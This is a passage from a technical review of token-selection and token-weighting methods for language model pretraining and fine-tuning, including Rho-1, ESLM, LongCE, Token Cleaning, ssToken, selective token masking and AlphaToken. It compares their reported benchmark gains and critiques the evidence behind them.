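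Rho-1 also tests a small reference model with a larger model in training. When TinyLlama, after its curated training, scored tokens for Llama-2-7B, the larger model's average rose only from 43.5 to 44.4. Mistral-7B gained 10.4 points with a reference model of its own size, though the two gains aren't strictly comparable because the base models differ. A small reference model would make the method much more attractive because it takes less compute. But a 1.1-billion-parameter model predicts most text worse than a 7-billion-parameter one, even after curated training, so the excess losses computed with it probably reflect the difference in size as much as anything about the tokens.

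Lin and colleagues offer further evidence by plotting accuracy against loss at five points during training. Accuracy on GSM8K and MATH rose as the loss on selected tokens fell and the loss on unselected tokens rose. They conclude that training on the unselected tokens may be harmful. The plot only weakly supports this, because selective training lowers one loss, lets the other rise and improves accuracy at the same time. Any two quantities that change steadily during one run will be correlated.

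### How much of the gain comes from the curated text

The curated tokens are not used in the main training run, but the reference model trained on them determines which web tokens are. One of the synthetic datasets in the curated mix, MetaMath, consists of questions that a language model rewrote from the training problems of GSM8K and MATH. Two of the nine tests, GSM8K and MATH, therefore closely resemble text that the reference model was trained on. This is legitimate because the test problems are separate, but it raises the question of whether Rho-1's results come from skipping bad tokens or from the half a billion curated tokens used to train the reference model.

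In one experiment without curated data, Lin and colleagues used a model trained on OpenWebMath to choose tokens from the same dataset. They kept tokens on which this reference model had low loss or low entropy (its probability was concentrated on a few possible next tokens), rather than selecting by excess loss. Requiring both conditions kept 60% of the tokens and raised the average from 21.5 to 24.8.

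That average covers six tests instead of nine. On the same six, the model with the curated reference averages 44.1, so the gain is about 23 points with curated data and about 3 without. Even the 3 points slightly overstate the gain, because 24.8 is the best of 21 settings that Lin and colleagues report. Most of the others scored between 22.6 and 23.9, and the two that used a single score to keep only half the tokens did worse than ordinary training. The typical gain seems to be about two points. Since this experiment changed the score as well as the reference model, it doesn't show how excess loss would have performed without curated text.

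Wang, Zhang and colleagues ran that comparison two years later. They found no public code, so they implemented the method from its description. They trained TinyLlama on a pool of 5 billion OpenWebMath tokens, keeping 60%, and ran everything five times. The target text was another 0.3 billion tokens of OpenWebMath in one version, and a blend of MetaMath and MAmmoTH, a collection of mathematical instructions, in the other. That blend is the only public part of the curated data that Lin and colleagues used. The table shows average accuracy on eight of the original nine tests.

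| Training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| TinyLlama before further training | 12.4 |
| All 5 billion tokens | 17.2 |
| A random 60% | 16.4 |
| Top 60% by excess loss, target text from OpenWebMath | 14.5 |
| Top 60% by excess loss, target text from MetaMath and MAmmoTH | 27.1 |

The large gain replicated, at 9.9 points, with a third of the training text and only part of the curated data. Without the curated data, the gain disappeared, and selection by excess loss did worse than both ordinary training and dropping tokens at random. Even in the successful run, accuracy on the MMLU questions fell from 20.4 to 18.4, which fits the idea that the method moves the model towards the curated text rather than towards mathematics in general.

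The loss on held-out target text supports the same conclusion. TinyLlama's loss on MetaMath and MAmmoTH text started at 1.26. Ordinary training on web pages reduced it only to 1.14, while training on selected tokens from the same pages reduced it to 0.59, even though the model never trained on any of the MetaMath and MAmmoTH text. Lin and colleagues saw a similar result in their own run and presented the lower loss on MetaMath as a sign that selection helps on downstream tasks. But MetaMath was also part of the reference model's training text, so it isn't an independent check.

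Wang, Zhang and colleagues also have a theoretical explanation. If the training text and the target text come from the same distribution, training on all of the text already minimises the loss on the target. With enough data, no selection rule can reach a lower loss, although a good rule may reach the same loss sooner. Selection can improve the final result only when the two distributions differ and the rule corrects the difference. The argument assumes unlimited data and training that finds the best possible parameters. No real run has either, so the small gains that Lin and colleagues got with their own corpus as the reference are consistent with it.

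Wang, Zhang and colleagues estimate the mismatch before doing any selection. They train an ordinary model and subtract its loss on the training text from its loss on the target text. They then correct for one text being harder than the other by computing the same difference for a model that hasn't had the extra training. The estimated mismatch was 0.016 for the OpenWebMath target and 0.158 for the curated one. When they mixed the two targets and raised the curated share from zero to one, the estimate rose steadily and the gain from selection rose from 0.3 to 14.1 points.

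Those gains come from *BLADE* (2026), a method from largely the same group, which keeps updating its reference model during training instead of freezing it at the start. With the curated target it averaged 31.3, against 27.1 for excess loss. The group benefits if its own method beats Rho-1, and its reimplementation of Rho-1 may have missed an important detail. Neither concern much affects the comparison between the two targets, because the same code produced both the success and the failure.

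The fine-tuning results in the original paper also hint that selective training mostly gives a model early exposure to the style of good worked solutions. Lin and colleagues fine-tuned the selectively trained and ordinary models on the same worked solutions, in which the model writes and runs short programs. On GSM8K, the selectively trained model's lead over the ordinary one shrank from 23.4 points to 8.0 for the small model and from 24.0 to 3.8 for the larger one. If the benefit is mostly early exposure, the lead should shrink once both models have trained on such solutions. The evidence isn't conclusive, because running programs changes what the test measures and higher scores leave less room for a lead.

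The obvious control is to train directly on the curated tokens. Lin and colleagues trained their reference model this way, but they don't report its test scores. They also don't report a run that mixes the curated text into the web text, which would have added 3% to the tokens, or 10% for three passes. Wang, Zhang and colleagues leave out both controls too. Without them, it is hard to say whether the scores add anything to the curated text or are an indirect way of delivering it. The indirect route might have real advantages, because a model may memorise a small set over three passes, while the web pages offer billions of varied places to apply the same skills. But direct training is much simpler and might just as well have matched Rho-1.

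Lin and colleagues tested models of up to 7 billion parameters on fewer than 100 billion tokens, and they acknowledge that very large models may learn to ignore useless text on their own. The method also depends on a good reference model, and Qin and colleagues object to the extra time and compute this takes. A better reference model doesn't always help. *Token Cleaning* (2025) found in fine-tuning experiments that a much stronger one gave no further gain on some benchmarks. *ESLM* (2025) uses no reference model and ranks tokens by the training model's own loss or entropy.

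## ESLM and long-context weights: choosing tokens without curated data

Without a reference model, a training program can judge tokens only by the model's own predictions, so a random session code looks like the best token to learn because it is hard to predict. Some researchers accept this and train mainly on surprising tokens, while others treat the most surprising tokens as errors and drop them. The program can also compute a second loss for each token without a second dataset, by hiding most of the earlier text from the model.

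### Training on the tail of the losses

In *ESLM* (Efficient Selective Language Modeling), Bal, Cevher and Muehlebach train on the surprising tokens, which they select using two measures of risk from finance. If α is the share of tokens to drop, the value-at-risk is the threshold that separates the highest-scoring 1 − α of the tokens from the rest, and the conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) is the average score of the tokens above that threshold.

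The six-token passage has losses of 9.0, 5.0, 4.0, 2.0, 1.5 and 0.2. If the score is the token's loss and α is 0.5, the method keeps the session code, the insult and "derivative". The threshold is then 4.0 and the CVaR is 18.0 / 3 = 6.0, compared with a plain average of 3.62. An α of 0.5 is extreme, though. The default of 0.1 drops only the easiest tenth of the tokens in a batch, which removes words like "the" and leaves nearly everything else in the loss, including the session code.

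The quantity that ESLM minimises is

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(\ell) = \min_{\eta}\left[\eta + \frac{1}{1-\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\,\max(0,\ \ell-\eta)\right]$$

and the value-at-risk is a value of η that attains the minimum. In the example, only two losses exceed 4.0, by 5.0 and 1.0. Their excess averages 1.0 over six tokens, dividing by 0.5 doubles it, and adding 4.0 gives 6.0 again. CVaR also equals the worst average loss that an adversary could produce by reweighting the tokens, provided that no token's weight rises above 1/(1 − α) times its normal value. Bal and colleagues use this link to explain why the method should help on unfamiliar text. At α = 0.1, however, the adversary can raise a weight by only 11%, so the protection is slight.

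Another version scores tokens by the entropy of the model's prediction, which doesn't depend on which token came next. If the model confidently predicts "the" and the text has "alkanes", the loss is high but the entropy is low. In Bal and colleagues' examples, the loss version favoured technical terms such as "alkanes", while the entropy version kept more punctuation and common function words. The CVaR formula describes only the loss version.

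The 2025 version of ESLM selected only tokens, but the revised version selects whole sequences first. It runs each 1,024-token sequence through the model's first one to three layers, makes a rough prediction from their output, and drops the sequences with the lowest scores. It then runs the remaining sequences through the full model and applies a second threshold to their tokens.

### Where ESLM's savings come from

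Bal and colleagues measure the computation used in training by counting floating-point operations. Their ablation, which removes parts of a method to see what each contributes, trains a 124-million-parameter model with GPT-2's architecture on a mixture from SlimPajama, an open text corpus. The table shows how much computation each method needed to reach an average loss of 2.60 on held-out text, relative to ordinary training on all tokens. A negative figure means the method needed less computation.

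| Method | Computation to reach the target loss |
|---|---|
| ESLM, sequences and then tokens | −16% |
| Sequence selection alone | −15% |
| Token reweighting alone | −2% |
| Dropping the lowest 10% of tokens by a fixed score | −2% |
| Rho-1 | +12% |
| Random token selection | +298% |

Sequence selection alone accounts for about nine tenths of the saving in computation. Adding token selection cut computation by a further 1.7%. Bal and colleagues call this a complementary benefit, but the table has no error margins, and a difference that small could easily disappear in a second run. The reported average saving for the 2025 version, which worked on tokens only, was 5.85% across three model sizes, so token selection may do better in other settings. The saving is still small for a method justified mainly by the value of choosing individual tokens.

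The imbalance arises because a sequence that the program drops early never reaches most of the model's layers, while a masked token still passes through all of them. Helm, Daheim and Gurevych (2025) say in *Token Weighting for Long-Range Language Modeling* that masking can't speed up even the backward pass, which computes gradients.

The random-selection figure is harder to believe. Dropping tokens at random makes the gradient noisier but doesn't bias it, so dropping a tenth of them should require roughly a tenth more computation, not four times as much. Random selection also reduced accuracy only slightly when Wang, Zhang and colleagues dropped 40% of tokens in their test of Rho-1. The description of the ablation doesn't give the share of tokens the random baseline dropped. The result may reflect a much higher share or a problem in that run, and it is weak support for the claim that ESLM's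 choice of tokens matters.

The comparison with Rho-1 is also less informative than it looks. Rho-1's reference model here was an ordinary GPT-2 checkpoint trained on the same corpus, with no curated text. Excess loss had already failed to help in that setting, and the 12% includes the overhead of running the reference model.

ESLM needed fewer operations than ordinary training to reach the target, but it took longer. Ordinary training took 5.3 hours, the loss version of ESLM 9.9 and the entropy version 11.7. Bal and colleagues blame hardware that handles irregular workloads badly. But they report average GPU utilisation of 91% to 93% for ESLM and 96% for ordinary training, and a gap of a few points can't explain why ESLM took about twice as long. For now, a developer who pays by the hour would spend more with this implementation than with ordinary training.

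The benchmark gains are also small. With equal computation, the 124-million-parameter model averaged 39.4% on nine benchmarks with the loss version and 38.4% with ordinary training. At 774 million parameters, ESLM gained 0.7 points on one text mixture and nothing on the other.

### Dropping high-loss text as noise

The opposite policy is to skip examples with high loss, since a surprising text may simply be wrong. In *Improved Natural Language Generation via Loss Truncation* (2020), Kang and Hashimoto train text generation models on pairs of inputs and reference outputs. They first train on all the data, because losses early in training are uninformative and would lead them to drop valid examples. After that, they keep a running estimate of the loss that only a fraction *c* of examples exceed, and skip the examples above it. They found that the examples dropped at this stage were mainly ones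 with invalid references.

*Training Dynamics for Text Summarization Models* (2021) applies the idea to single tokens. If a reference summary includes a detail that isn't in the article, the model can't infer it, and the loss on those tokens tends to stay high. The researchers trained BART, a pretrained text-generation model, normally for 5,000 steps, then left high-loss tokens out of the loss for another 5,000. Its summaries were more factually consistent than the ordinary model's, overlapped with the reference summaries to a similar degree, and reworded the article about as much.

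Loss alone can't separate a token that contradicts a confident prediction from one that the model was merely unsure about. *Error Norm Truncation* (2023) uses a score that can. The error norm is the distance between the model's whole predicted distribution and the distribution that puts all its probability on the actual token:

$$\sqrt{\big(1-p(x_i)\big)^2 + \sum_{v \neq x_i} p(v)^2}$$

If the model gives the actual token a probability of 1%, the loss is 4.6 however the other 99% is distributed. The error norm is 1.40 if that 99% is all on one wrong token, and about 0.99 if it is spread evenly over 99 tokens. Truncating by error norm therefore drops the token in the first case before the one in the second, which makes sense if the model is usually right when it is confident. But it would often keep a random session code, because a good model wouldn't predict one confidently.

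To test the score, the researchers trained translation models from English into German, French, Italian and Spanish, dropping a share of the sentence pairs by loss, by error norm or at random. Dropping by error norm gave the best average translation quality at every share they tried. They also tested robustness by corrupting a million English–French pairs, either replacing the French with a copy of the English or shuffling the French words.

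How to treat hard tokens depends mostly on why they are hard. In translation and summarisation, the input should largely determine the output, so the tokens with the highest loss under a trained model are often errors in the data. In pretraining from scratch, many high-loss tokens are rare words, names and facts that the model hasn't learned yet, and dropping them would remove much of what it could learn from the text. In the six-token passage, dropping the third of tokens with the highest loss usefully removes the session code and the insult, but dropping the top half also removes "derivative".

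Bal and colleagues tested ESLM on noisy data by replacing 5% or 10% of the target tokens with random ones. Random targets have some of the highest losses, so a rule that favours high losses should do badly here. ESLM still reached the target loss with 5.4% and 5.8% less computation than ordinary training, which Bal and colleagues present as evidence of robustness. The mild setting probably explains this result, since dropping the easiest tenth of the tokens raises the share of corrupted targets only from 5% to about 5.6%. A test at α = 0.5 would be more demanding.

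### Comparing a long context with a short one

A model can also serve as its own point of comparison. Fang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *What is Wrong with Perplexity for Long-context Language Modeling?*, compute each token's probability twice, once with all the earlier text and once with only the last few tokens, for example 64. The long-short difference is

$$\Delta_i = \log p_{\text{long}}(x_i) - \log p_{\text{short}}(x_i)$$

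Long-context weights are based on how much a token's loss drops when the model sees the distant text. The drop identifies tokens that depend on that earlier text, which matter to developers who want models to use long documents.

Fang and colleagues checked the score on LongEval, a test in which a model has to find one line in a long prompt and report the number on it. Most of the answer is fixed wording that a model can predict without the document, and only the number requires finding the line. For Mixtral-8x7B, a cut-off on the difference separated the number's tokens from the wording with 85.6% accuracy. Some of the wording also had a large difference but remained improbable even with the full text, and excluding such tokens raised the accuracy to 98.2%. In a collection of government reports, fewer than 10% of tokens had a difference above 2.

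Their training loss, LongCE, gives such tokens more weight and needs no second model. *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention* (2026) writes the weight as $\min\{e^{\Delta_i}, 5\}$, the ratio of the two probabilities, capped at 5. Fang and colleagues report consistent gains over ordinary fine-tuning on several models, up to 22% on LongEval. LongEval tests the kind of retrieval that the weights emphasise, so gains on ordinary long documents may well be smaller.

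Helm and colleagues use a similar comparison to extend a model's context, the amount of text it can take in at once. They give an example from *One Hundred Years of Solitude*, in which the character Melquíades reappears after 10,000 tokens away. The table shows some of the losses from two models, with contexts of about 32,000 and 8,000 tokens. The third column of figures gives the result of applying the LongCE formula to these losses.

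| Token | Loss, long context | Loss, short context | LongCE weight | Helm and colleagues' score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "inspired" | 8.75 | 8.49 | 0.77 | 0.26 |
| "prints" | 7.82 | 8.82 | 2.72 | 1.00 |
| "one" | 4.54 | 4.40 | 0.87 | 0.14 |
| "Mel" | 3.76 | 4.84 | 2.94 | 1.08 |
| "of" | 0.02 | 0.02 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

Ranking by loss, as ESLM does, would put "inspired" first. Excess loss, with the short-context model as the reference, would put "Mel" last, since the model in training already predicts it better than the reference does. Helm and colleagues use the absolute difference between the two losses, so a token scores highly if either model predicts it clearly better than the other. They reason that a token the short-context model predicts better is learnable but not yet learned. That seems doubtful for "inspired", because both models gave the word a probability of less than one in 4,000.

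They turn the scores into weights in two ways. Sparse weighting keeps a fixed share of the highest-scoring tokens and drops the rest. Dense weighting gives every token

$$w_i = \lambda + (1-\lambda)\,\frac{N\,|\Delta_i|}{\sum_j |\Delta_j|}$$

where $N$ is the number of tokens in the sequence and λ controls how close the weights stay to 1. The scorer is either a frozen copy of the original model or the model in training with a shortened context.

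Helm and colleagues extended the context length of Llama-3 8B, an open model, from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens by training it on 2 billion tokens of old books. LongBench and RULER test how well a model uses long texts, and MMLU tests its knowledge with short questions.

| Training | MMLU | LongBench | RULER | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extended context, no further training | 62.3 | 38.2 | 77.9 | 59.5 |
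| Equal weights | 63.4 | 44.4 | 89.9 | 65.9 |
| Sparse, model scores itself | 60.2 | 46.5 | 90.4 | 65.7 |
| Dense, model scores itself | 62.9 | 45.1 | 90.1 | 66.0 |
| Sparse, frozen scorer | 63.7 | 45.1 | 90.4 | 66.4 |
| Dense, frozen scorer | 63.1 | 43.9 | 90.3 | 65.8 |

Ordinary training on long books produced most of the improvement, and the best weighting added half a point to the average. Helm and colleagues chose λ by comparing scores on these benchmarks, which favours their method a little. The sparse self-scoring model gained the most on LongBench, 2.1 points, but lost 3.2 on MMLU. The first 8,000 tokens of each sequence have the same context in both passes, so their scores are zero and the model never trains on them.

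When Helm and colleagues kept only tokens that the short-context model predicted better, which amounts to ranking by excess loss, the RULER score fell to 77.7, the level before any training. Keeping only tokens that the long context helped gave 85.3, also worse than equal weights, and lowered MMLU to 59.3. Many of these tokens had loss differences only slightly above zero, because losses fall a little with more context anyway. *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention* deals with this by raising a token's weight only if the difference exceeds 1 and the short context has at least 128 tokens. All other tokens keep a weight of 1.

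Self-scoring worked even for Phi-2, a 2.7-billion-parameter model that did very badly just after Helm and colleagues extended its context from 2,000 to 32,000 tokens, although a model that can't use distant text gives little sign of which tokens depend on it. The frozen scorer fell short on Phi-2, perhaps because the model in training had moved too far from it. For Llama-3 8B, a frozen 1-billion-parameter scorer did about as well as one of the model's own size, and Helm and colleagues conclude that the scorer's size matters little. Using a small scorer would greatly reduce the compute needed for scoring, but the results in those runs were all within about a point of equal weighting, so the experiment could show little difference between scorers.

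## Token Cleaning: dropping uninformative tokens in fine-tuning

Developers can check every example in a fine-tuning set, but even a good example contains many tokens that the model doesn't need to learn. In an example from Qin and colleagues, the prompt asks for a type of organic compound and the response starts "One type of organic compound is an alkane". A pretrained model can predict most of that by repeating the question. Only "alkane" answers the question, but ordinary fine-tuning gives it the same weight as "of".

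Fine-tuning code usually masks the prompt already, but the share of tokens this removes from the loss varies a lot between datasets. *Token Cleaning* uses a pool of examples from five public datasets. Examples from Flan v2 average 475 prompt tokens and 39 response tokens, so masking the prompt removes 92% of the tokens. Examples from WizardLM have longer responses, and masking removes 23%.

The method then chooses which response tokens to keep. The researchers treat this as a labelling problem in which every token has a true label, 1 if it is worth learning and 0 if it isn't. Ordinary fine-tuning labels every prompt token 0 and every response token 1, so some of the response labels are wrong, and cleaning is meant to correct them.

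### Scoring a token by the effect of an update

Start with a base model with parameters $\theta$ and fine-tune it on some data, which gives new parameters $\theta'$. The influence of this update on a token is the token's loss after the update minus its loss before. The score is the negative of that:

$$s_i = \ell_i(\theta) - \ell_i(\theta')$$

If the update reduced the loss on "alkane" from 3.0 to 0.5, the influence is −2.5 and the score is 2.5. A token whose loss was 0.1 before the update can't score above 0.1.

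*Token Cleaning* assumes that the updated model is better than the original, so it treats a fall in a token's loss after the update as a sign that the token is worth learning. Its scores are therefore only as good as the updated model is at the task. If the token were already known to be good, the same fall in loss would instead show that the update had improved the model.

The formula is the same as Rho-1's excess loss, with $\theta'$ as the reference model and $\theta$ as the model in training before any updates. *Token Cleaning* can score all the data in advance, whereas Rho-1 keeps updating its scores during training.

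*Token Cleaning* also ranks the tokens of the whole dataset together and keeps a fixed share, 60% by default, so it can drop every token of a poor example and keep nearly all of a good one. The researchers compare this with a baseline they call Rho, which keeps the same share of every example. That rule is stricter than the original, because Lin and colleagues ranked tokens across batches of about a million.

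### A fixed scorer or one that keeps learning

The pool has 50,000 examples, which an earlier method chose from 300,000 using quality ratings by language models. The researchers split it into five parts of 10,000 and fine-tune the base model on all response tokens of one part to get the initial reference model.

In fixed-model cleaning, the base model and this reference model score the whole pool once, and the base model then trains on the tokens that remain. The pool includes the 10,000 examples used to train the reference model, so their tokens probably score too high. The effect should be small because the reference model trained on each example only once.

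In self-evolving cleaning, the reference model scores only the next part of the data. It then trains on the tokens it kept, and the improved model scores the part after that. The last reference model is the final product. The paper is inconsistent about the comparison model, which is a fixed base model in the text but the previous reference model in the algorithm. Scores against a fixed base would reflect everything learned since the start, while scores from the algorithm as printed reflect only what was learned in the latest round.

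The researchers justify cleaning with an upper bound on the error of the trained model. It has two terms:

$$\text{error} \le \eta + \sqrt{\frac{2\log(4/\delta)}{M}}$$

Here $\eta$ is the share of wrong labels, $M$ is the number of tokens and $\delta$ is the probability that the bound fails. Cleaning can reduce $\eta$, but it also leaves fewer tokens, which increases the other term. If 40 of 100 response tokens aren't worth learning, training on all 100 gives 40% wrong labels. A scorer that drops 30 of those 40 and 10 good tokens gives 20%, because the 10 uninformative tokens it keeps and the 10 good tokens it drops all count as wrong. Dropping 40 tokens at random gives about 48% on average, which is worse than not cleaning. The scorer therefore needs both good precision and good recall.

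If $r$ is the share of tokens kept, cleaning has the better bound when

$$\eta_{\text{all}} - \eta_{\text{clean}} \ge \sqrt{\frac{2\log(4/\delta)}{M}}\left(\sqrt{\frac{1}{r}}-1\right)$$

The pool has about 16 million response tokens. With $r$ at 60% and 95% confidence, cleaning has to reduce the share of wrong labels by only 0.02 percentage points. This figure is too low, because the proof treats tokens as independent and tokens in the same response aren't. But even if each example counted as a single token, the required reduction would be about 0.4 points. Under the theory, almost any real improvement in labels at this scale outweighs the loss of tokens, but the theory doesn't establish whether a given scorer improves them.

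A self-updating scorer risks widening early differences in performance between tasks. If the first round of training improves the reference model on some kind of task, it will pick better tokens for that task, which makes the next reference model better still. If that round makes the model worse at a task, it picks worse tokens and the damage grows. The researchers call this the Matthew effect, after the idea that the rich get richer and the poor get poorer.

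Their results fit this, though they sorted the benchmarks into those that improved and those that declined only after seeing the scores. With Llama-3.2-3B, accuracy on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, rose from 45.5 to 51.1 over four rounds. Accuracy on the MMLU knowledge questions fell from 57.3 to 56.2, which could also be ordinary forgetting. The benchmarks that decline also differ between models. On LogiQA, a logic test, the 3B model improved slightly, while Llama-3.1-8B fell from 28.7 to 26.1, just below its score before any fine-tuning. A developer would need held-out tests for every ability they care about to notice such declines in time.

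### What cleaning gained

The table shows averages over seven benchmarks. The paper's printed averages for Mistral-7B don't match its individual scores, so the table uses averages recomputed from those scores.

| Training | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 44.2 | 50.4 | 53.9 |
| All response tokens | 49.9 | 56.7 | 54.6 |
| Random 60% | 49.4 | 56.6 | 54.5 |
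| Top 60% of each example (Rho baseline) | 51.5 | 58.5 | 54.5 |
| Fixed-model cleaning | 52.0 | 58.9 | 55.2 |
| Self-evolving cleaning | 53.0 | 59.2 | 55.0 |

The paper's main reported gain of 6.3% is relative, and equals 3.1 points on the smallest model. The gain on Mistral is about half a point. Ranking tokens across the whole pool instead of within each example added roughly half a point, so most of the benefit on the Llama models comes from the token scores.

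The gains are also concentrated in two benchmarks. On Llama-3.1-8B, self-evolving cleaning raised scores by 12.1 points on TruthfulQA and 5.5 on TydiQA, a multilingual question-answering benchmark. Scores on the other five benchmarks fell slightly overall. Cleaning clearly has an effect on those two benchmarks, but the average makes the improvement look general.

The exact share of tokens kept has a fairly small effect on the score. With fixed-model cleaning on the 3B model, keeping 30% of tokens gave 51.8 and keeping 60% gave 52.0. Keeping 90% gave 51.0, still above the 49.9 from training on all tokens.

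The choice of reference model matters more. When the reference was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a much stronger model overall, fixed-model cleaning averaged only 49.0 on the 3B model, worse than no cleaning. The larger model scores just 21.6 on TydiQA, and cleaning with it reduced the 3B model's TydiQA score from 52.6 to 39.2. The researchers suspect that the larger model isn't better on text like that in the pool. Rho-1's gain likewise depended on what its reference model had been trained on.

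### ssToken: the model's own progress as the score

Qin and colleagues' method, ssToken, scores each token by its loss under an earlier version of the model being trained, in practice the base model before fine-tuning, minus its loss under the current model. It therefore needs no separate reference model. The score is the *Token Cleaning* formula with the current model as $\theta'$.

Qin and colleagues acknowledge that the two models are identical at the start, so early selection is close to random. Later in training, the score also differs from excess loss. Suppose the base model's loss on "alkane" was 3.0 and a reference model's is 0.5. When the current model's loss reaches 0.1, the excess loss is −0.4 and Rho-1 would drop the token as learned. Under ssToken the score is 2.9, which ranks the token near the top even though the model has almost nothing left to learn from it. A token whose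 loss hasn't fallen yet scores near zero and may be dropped before the model learns it. The method therefore removes tokens that the model knew before fine-tuning, but not those it has learned since.

The other half of the score uses attention. For each response token, ssToken sums its attention to the prompt in one of the model's deeper layers and averages this over the attention heads. The idea is that a response token that draws heavily on the prompt is probably important for following the instruction. Qin and colleagues chose this measure because every response token can see the whole prompt, whereas counting the attention a token receives would favour early tokens, since more tokens come after them. Their measure is still biased towards early tokens. A token's attention adds up to 1 across the tokens it can see, so less tends to be left for the prompt as the response gets longer.

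The final score averages the two parts, after rescaling the loss part to run from 0 to 1 within each example. Qin and colleagues built their data pool the same way as *Token Cleaning*, reran the earlier methods on it and tested on ten benchmarks. They kept 60% of tokens, or 80% for the largest model.

| Training | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B | Qwen-2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All response tokens | 50.4 | 57.5 | 59.7 | 64.5 |
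| Random tokens | 49.8 | 57.4 | 58.7 | 64.6 |
| Rho-1 | 51.7 | 59.0 | 58.5 | 64.8 |
| *Token Cleaning*, better of its two versions | 51.9 | 59.1 | 58.8 | 64.9 |
| ssToken | 52.5 | 59.4 | 60.5 | 65.8 |

These averages aren't comparable with those in *Token Cleaning* because the benchmarks differ. ssToken scores highest throughout the table, beating *Token Cleaning* by 0.3 to 1.7 points. On one Qwen model, the older methods did about as well as ordinary fine-tuning, and on the other they did worse. Qin and colleagues don't report how much scores varied between repeated runs, so the smallest leads may be noise.

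They also tested the two halves separately. On Llama-3.1-8B, the loss part alone averaged 58.6 and the attention part alone 57.8, compared with 57.5 for ordinary training. On Qwen-2.5-14B, the attention part scored higher, at 65.6 against 64.6 for the loss part. Attention seems to account for most of the gain on Qwen, where the loss-based methods had little effect.

### Masking surprising tokens to prevent forgetting

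Fine-tuning on one task can make a model worse at others, which researchers call forgetting. In *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Fine-Tuning via Low-Perplexity Token Learning*, Wu, Tam and colleagues (2025) start from the observation that a model forgets less when it trains on responses written by a language model than on ones written by people. They suspected the difference came from how predictable the text is.

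The perplexity of a single token is one divided by the probability the model gave it. On MBPP, a set of Python programming problems, the human solutions averaged a perplexity of 4.83 under Llama 3 8B Instruct, while correct solutions sampled from the model itself averaged 1.16. Selective token masking aims for similarly low perplexity using human data. Before training, it computes each response token's perplexity under the original model and masks every token above 2.5, that is, those the model gave a probability below 40%.

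Selective token masking does nearly the reverse of *Token Cleaning*. In the six-token passage, every word except "the" has a perplexity above 2.5, so this method would drop "derivative" along with the session code. In real responses, most tokens are predictable, and the threshold masks only 20% to 24% of tokens.

Ordinary fine-tuning of Llama 3 8B Instruct on MBPP lowered its scores on other tasks by an average of 34.7% relative to the original model, and masking cut this drop to 0.2%. The MBPP score fell by 2.2% with ordinary fine-tuning and rose by 3.2% with masking. Computing the mask took under five minutes of GPU time, whereas generating and checking the model's own solutions took 16.8 hours.

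The comparison is weaker than it looks, because a fine-tuning run that makes the model worse at the task it trains on has probably gone wrong. Wu and colleagues also tried smaller learning rates. At the lowest rate, the model trained without masking lost only 1.6% on other tasks and gained 1.3% on MBPP. Masking still did better, gaining 1.4% on other tasks and 2.2% on MBPP, but the gap was much smaller.

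Their ablation on Gemma 2 2B also complicates the explanation. Masking the quarter of tokens with the highest perplexity eliminated the forgetting. Masking a random quarter reduced it from 38.2% to 8.6%, and masking the most predictable quarter reduced it to 7.9%. If surprising tokens were the only cause, masking predictable ones shouldn't have helped. Masking only the tokens with a perplexity above 1,000, about 6% of the total, reduced forgetting to 2.9%, so a small share of very surprising tokens accounted for most of it.

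Masking may work mainly because it keeps the model close to where it started. Ordinary training changed the Llama model's weights by 17.75, while masking changed them by 0.55. Wu and colleagues argue that small weight changes don't fully explain masking's effect, since dropout and weight decay kept the changes about as small and the models still lost between 3.5% and 11.2% on other tasks. But penalising changes in the model's output probabilities left a loss of only 0.2% and improved the MBPP score by 2.2%, with a weight change that the paper prints as zero. A gain of around 3% from masking is therefore weak evidence that the model learned anything, since a model that hardly changed gained 2.2%.

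*Fine-Tuning LLMs for Translation* (2026) describes two refinements. Confident-conflict masking, like error norm truncation, drops tokens that contradict a confident prediction, but its reason is that fitting them overwrites that prediction. Masking still discards useful tokens, so entropy-adaptive fine-tuning keeps every token and reduces the weight of those where the model's prediction was confident. Both refinements would be less likely than a plain threshold to drop or down-weight "alkane", since a model may not predict with confidence which compound the response will name.

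### AlphaToken and a matched comparison

*Token Cleaning* selects tokens for the new task, while selective token masking mostly protects old abilities. With AlphaToken, Liu and colleagues try to measure these two effects separately, scoring each token by how its gradient aligns with the gradient of a validation loss.

The adaptation part uses 32 held-out examples of the new task. Comparing full gradients for every token would take far too much memory, but for a single layer the gradient of a token's loss is a product of two short lists of numbers, the layer's input $h$ and the error signal $\delta$ at its output. The alignment between token $t$ and validation token $v$ then becomes

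$$\langle \delta_t, \delta_v\rangle\,\langle h_t, h_v\rangle$$

which needs only numbers that ordinary training already computes. Liu and colleagues sum this over the last three layers. They add a similar term for the token's effect on the losses of the next 32 tokens, weighted by how much attention those tokens pay to it.

The stability part is harder because a developer rarely has the original pretraining data to test for forgetting. Liu and colleagues instead measure how far each parameter has moved from its original value, giving more weight to parameters that strongly affect the original model's predictions. A token scores well on stability if training on it would move those parameters back toward their original values. The method adds the two scores and keeps the highest-scoring half of the response tokens in each batch.

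Liu and colleagues fine-tuned models on Magicoder, a set of programming examples. They used the same data, training budget and tests for every method, so these figures can be compared directly. General ability is the average of four benchmarks, and coding is the score on HumanEval. LESS selects whole examples instead of tokens.

| Training | Llama-3.2-3B, general | Llama-3.2-3B, coding | Gemma-3-4B, general | Gemma-3-4B, coding |
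|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.7 | 28.7 | 51.2 | 35.4 |
| All response tokens | 40.3 | 44.6 | 45.2 | 58.8 |
| LESS (whole examples) | 43.4 | 42.2 | 48.4 | 57.2 |
| *Token Cleaning* | 43.5 | 40.9 | 48.9 | 57.1 |
| Selective token masking | 44.5 | 41.5 | 50.0 | 54.0 |
| ssToken | 43.5 | 42.9 | 49.4 | 57.5 |
| AlphaToken | 45.5 | 44.0 | 50.3 | 62.2 |

All three earlier token methods reduced forgetting but improved coding less than ordinary fine-tuning did. Selective token masking preserved general ability best of the three and had the lowest coding score on Gemma, as expected from its design. Selecting whole examples with LESS worked about as well as *Token Cleaning*, so selecting individual tokens isn't an advantage in itself.

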